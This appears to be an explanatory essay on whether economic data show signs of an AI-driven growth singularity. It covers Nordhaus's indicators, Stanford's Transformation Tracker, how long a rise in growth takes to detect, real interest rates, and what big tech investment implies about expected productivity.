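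In Nordhaus's model, people produce output with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Labour grows slowly, while information capital improves by a fixed percentage every year. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links. If it is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with information capital until growth follows this equation:

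*growth of output = h + s × (output ÷ capital)*

Here *h* is the yearly improvement in information capital and *s* is the share of output that people invest. Output per unit of capital also grows at the rate *h*, so the growth rate never stops rising. For example, growth is 20% if *h* is 10%, *s* is 20% and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Ten years later, each dollar of capital produces about $1.36 a year and growth is 37%.

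The early stages can be slow. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed labour force, 10% annual improvement and an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. It passes 20% a year when the owners of capital receive about 80% of national income.

| Indicator | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | exceed 1 | about 1, so ambiguous |
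| Productivity growth | rise | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital share of income | rise towards 100% | rising by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | rise faster and faster | falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rise towards 100% | rising, although the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen |
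| TFP growth outside information technology | rise, if statisticians are missing improvements in technology | no broad rise |

The last test addresses the argument that official figures miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers and software were improving faster than statisticians realised, the industries that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured TFP would grow faster.

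Nordhaus also checked what consumers do when a product gets cheaper. If they spent a growing share of their money on the fastest-improving products, those products would raise total growth. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, the categories with the largest price falls tended to lose share slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, but information technology's share rose as its prices fell.

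Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and estimated that the capital share would reach 80% around 2100, while information capital's share of all capital would take more than a century to reach that level. If the capital share rose from its latest figure of 47.3% at his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, so more than a decade of new data has hardly changed the date. He calls such projections primitive, and extending a straight line is particularly unreliable when a process might speed up.

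### The Transformation Tracker

Erik Brynjolfsson's research group at Stanford has turned the idea into a set of 12 indicators called the Transformation Tracker. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains that the group kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. The group dropped the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity growth because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of either.

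It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio would move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, whereas the lab thinks it would eventually fall as each machine produced more. Much of this disagreement is about how to measure capital. If a new machine is twice as good as an old one, Nordhaus counts it as two, so capital can grow faster than output in his figures even if the number of machines doesn't.

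To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It assumes that the indicator has stayed at the trend's 2010 value since that year, apart from random variation like that in the earlier data. On that assumption, it simulates many paths for the years after 2019 and compares them with the indicator's average over the past year. An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

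These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth of output; growth of TFP; growth of labour productivity; growth of energy consumption; two measures of how much spending goes to capital along the whole supply chain |
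| Contradictory | none |

The supply-chain measures are the most direct test of whether machines are starting to build machines. When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays the workers who assembled it, mined the metals and delivered the parts. The rest goes to the owners of the factories, mines and trucks. If the owners' share reached 100%, the industry could expand without any workers. In electronics, that share is flat or falling slightly.

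The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong in May. By July, only the rating for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

Six of the 12 indicators count as mild or strong evidence, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. But in the simulations every trend stops in 2010, so an indicator that kept rising at its old rate will tend to score highly. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself, and it notes that both strong indicators are continuing a historical upward trend. The strong ratings therefore don't show that anything changed after AI became widespread.

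### How long a rise takes to show

A neutral rating is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real change. Statisticians call that probability the power of the test. The 16 quarters of data needed to tell 3% growth from 2% give only about an even chance of detecting the difference, because bad luck will push the measured rise below the cut-off half the time. An 80% chance requires more data:

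*quarters needed = (2.8 × typical quarterly error ÷ rise in growth)²*

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Time needed if a typical quarter is 2 points off | Time needed if it is 3 points off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31 years | 71 years |
| 1 point | 8 years | 18 years |
| 2 points | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5 points | under 6 months | under a year |

These times are optimistic because they assume that economists know the old growth rate exactly, that the error in one quarter is unrelated to the error in the next, and that nobody revises the data.

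By the same arithmetic, the tracker's neutral rating for output growth is only weak evidence against a one-point rise. If quarterly errors are typically two points, the error in a one-year average is about one point. The rating would then be neutral 60% of the time if growth had not changed and 40% of the time if it had risen by one point. A neutral rating would be almost impossible after a five-point rise, so it is good evidence that explosive growth has not begun.

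The recent rise in labour productivity growth is close to the threshold of statistical significance. The Chicago Fed (2026) calculates that quarterly productivity growth averaged an annualised 1.1% in 2011–19 and 2.5% from 2023 to the middle of 2026. If growth in a typical quarter differs from the average by 2 percentage points, the increase is just significant at the usual 95% level, but if it differs by 2.5 points, the increase is not significant. The Stanford lab's baseline includes the computer boom of the late 1990s, which makes recent productivity growth look less unusual.

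It takes even longer to establish that growth keeps rising. If the growth rate rose by half a percentage point every year, and quarterly errors were two points, economists would need about seven years of data for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant upward trend. Growth would by then be 3.5 points higher. They would notice much sooner that growth was unusually fast, but they couldn't yet say whether it had jumped once or was still rising.

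### A capital share that was already rising

The capital share looks like the tracker's strongest evidence, and labour's record-low share of 52.7% makes it look stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the past year, while output per hour grew 2.4%.

But the fall in labour's share started long before generative AI. If the capital share has risen by 0.47 points a year since 2010, it is now about 7.5 points higher, and nearly 6 of those points came before ChatGPT's release. Nordhaus warned that economists didn't understand why the capital share was rising. Capital income in these statistics is everything that isn't workers' pay, including depreciation, payments for minerals, and the income of landlords and small proprietors.

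Depreciation matters because AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If a company buys a server for $3 million and earns $750,000 a year from it for four years, it only recovers what it paid. Statisticians still count the whole $3 million as income from capital. An investment boom in short-lived equipment can therefore raise the capital share without making the owners richer. High oil and gas prices can also raise the capital share in a country that produces a lot of both.

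Jobs data give a better idea of whether AI is the cause. The Stanford lab uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare occupations by AI exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The gap is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and risen by 2.0% in the least exposed.

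Workers of that age made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. If about two-fifths of them were in the most exposed jobs, the gap would lower total employment by less than 0.2% a year and labour's share of output by less than 0.1 percentage points. That is too small to explain much of the long decline. AI may not have caused even that much. The lab cites one study that attributes the weak hiring of young people to remote work, and Humlum and Vestergaard's work on Denmark, which found the same pattern by age but no connection with whether firms encouraged workers to use AI.

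A rise in the capital share would be better evidence of AI's influence if it were clearly faster than the old trend and concentrated in industries where AI had taken over work.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they can change before faster growth shows up in economic statistics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise well before AI transforms the economy. People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

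The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

*r = ρ + g/σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *ρ* is people's impatience, the extra return they would want even if they didn't expect to get richer. *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another in response to interest rates. Chow and colleagues use *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1, so growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If people are twice as willing to shift their spending (*σ* = 2), growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%.

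The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money. We therefore can't tell from high interest rates whether investors expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

Some evidence suggests that the rule works in practice. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-protected government bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Such bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few separate 20-year periods to compare. Chow and colleagues also used forecasts from 89 countries and found that real interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. None of these data include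 growth anywhere near 30%.

### A small chance of explosive growth

Bond yields are much less sensitive to a small chance of explosive growth than the Ramsey rule might suggest. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that consumption grows by 30% a year for the next decade, and a 90% chance that it grows by 1%. Average expected growth is 3.9%, which gives a real interest rate of 4.9% under the rule. But an extra dollar is worth far more to people if they end up poor than if they end up rich, so the low-growth case has more influence on the price of a bond. Averaging the value of a ten-year bond across the two cases gives a yield of only about 3.0%, one point higher than with no chance of explosive growth.

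Other assumptions can remove the effect or reverse it. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as before. Greater uncertainty about the future also gives people a reason to save, which can lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca with a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca had argued earlier that competition for wealth could push rates up long before any breakthrough, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025).

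### Why real yields have risen

Real interest rates have risen a lot over the past year. The American government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 1.84% in November 2025, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). By 2 December 2026 the ten-year real yield was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07%, so the two kinds of bond would return the same if inflation averaged only about 2.2% a year. Fear of high inflation over the next decade therefore explains little of the rise.

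In the example above, a one-point increase would result if investors went from ruling out explosive growth to giving it a 10% chance. The same increase could also happen because governments or companies wanted to borrow more, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument online, real rates for 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. Yields have since risen, which weakens that conclusion, but they are not exceptional. The 30-year real yield was 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced that bond in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). It reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, though prices were erratic then because few people traded the bonds.

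Monetary policy is probably part of the explanation. With the Fed expected to raise its short-term rate, the two-year yield has climbed to 4.86%, and the ten-year yield is only 0.2 points higher. If investors were confident that growth would rise sharply around 2030, they would expect much higher interest rates then, and long-term yields should be well above short-term ones. But monetary policy can't explain every movement. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, reports that the ten-year yield was falling at the end of November even as the Fed prepared to raise rates.

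Government borrowing is another likely cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a disagreement among Fed governors about the neutral rate. Christopher Waller warned that large budget deficits would raise it, while Stephen Miran argued that tariffs and other recent policies were strongly lowering it.

AI spending can also raise interest rates, whether or not it pays off. But the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, because a decline in house building offset the AI boom. It also reports that technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption. Since the Ramsey rule links the neutral rate to consumption growth, growth concentrated in technology should have a smaller effect on that rate.

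The ordinary 30-year yield also fell from 5.66% on 5 October to 5.30% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). AI systems kept improving over that period, so yields should have risen if AI progress were the main thing driving them. Bond prices are good evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of explosive growth within a few years. They don't show whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%, or whether their view is correct.

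### What companies' spending implies

Technology companies have much more at stake in AI than the average bondholder. In a June 2026 paper, Wachter and Wachter infer how much productivity growth would make the investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle worthwhile. They assume that the companies invest until one more dollar of equipment would only just earn its required return.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of all the companies' equipment wears out each year, which implies that they owned about $620 billion of it.

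They expect the companies to invest $2,452 billion in total from 2024 to 2027. An increase in productivity by a factor of 2.69 accounts for that sum as follows:

| Purpose of the investment | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Replacing a quarter of the original equipment | 155 |
| Increasing the stock from 620 to about 1,670 | 1,050 |
| Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of three more years | 1,250 |
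| Total | about 2,450 |

The AI sector, as Wachter and Wachter define it, made up 3.1% of American output before the boom. In their "moderate" scenario, the sector's output grows to 2.7 times its original level while the rest of the economy stays the same, which raises GDP by about 5%.

For the larger gains, the paper assumes a 50% chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

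| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | one | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens, and they justify it by citing the wide range of industry forecasts. With a 10% chance in each year, the same model would give the singularity scenario a probability of 1% instead of 25%. The headline range of 5 to 58 points therefore results mostly from that assumption.

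From share prices, they infer a 4% chance each year of another jump after 2030. Dividends on large American companies' shares were about 1% of share prices in May 2026. If shareholders require a real return of 8%, dividends must grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. But the 8% includes an assumed 5 percentage points for the risk of owning shares. If investors require only 3 points, the implied growth is less than 5% a year.

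Even with these large gains, the safe interest rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors require from shares rises by about three points, because the gains are so uncertain. Faster growth would also make the government's debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield on its bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If this model is right, bond yields are a poor way to detect an AI boom.

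### Beliefs and outcomes

Investment reflects what managers expect AI to earn, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter themselves give the example of the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The same calculation at that time would have implied a huge rise in productivity. If AI companies have made a similar mistake, they will cut investment and some may go bankrupt, but their spending until then will look the same as in a real boom.

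The companies could also overinvest as a group even if each has a sensible plan. Suppose five companies compete for a $500 billion market, and each builds enough data centres to serve half of it because it expects to beat the others. Together they have built enough for a $1.25 trillion market. Wachter and Wachter check how much this might matter by applying their method to each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied increase in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Each company's spending still implies high expectations, but this doesn't show that all the companies' plans could succeed together.

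The investment figures have weaknesses too. No company had published official plans for 2027, so the $1,090 billion for that year is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate. The totals include Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, and they are not adjusted for higher prices. If some of the money is for breakthroughs that managers expect later, they think the improvement so far is smaller than 2.7 times. But cautious managers, or companies that limit capacity to keep prices high, would invest less than the technology justifies.

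Wachter and Wachter also hold the rest of the economy constant. If each extra dollar of AI output displaced 50 cents of output elsewhere, the moderate scenario would add less than 3% to GDP instead of 5%.

The model predicts that the AI sector's output will rise from about $870 billion a year before the boom to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027, so people can check it fairly soon. If customers are paying for far less than that by then, the companies will have overestimated what their equipment can earn, at least for now.
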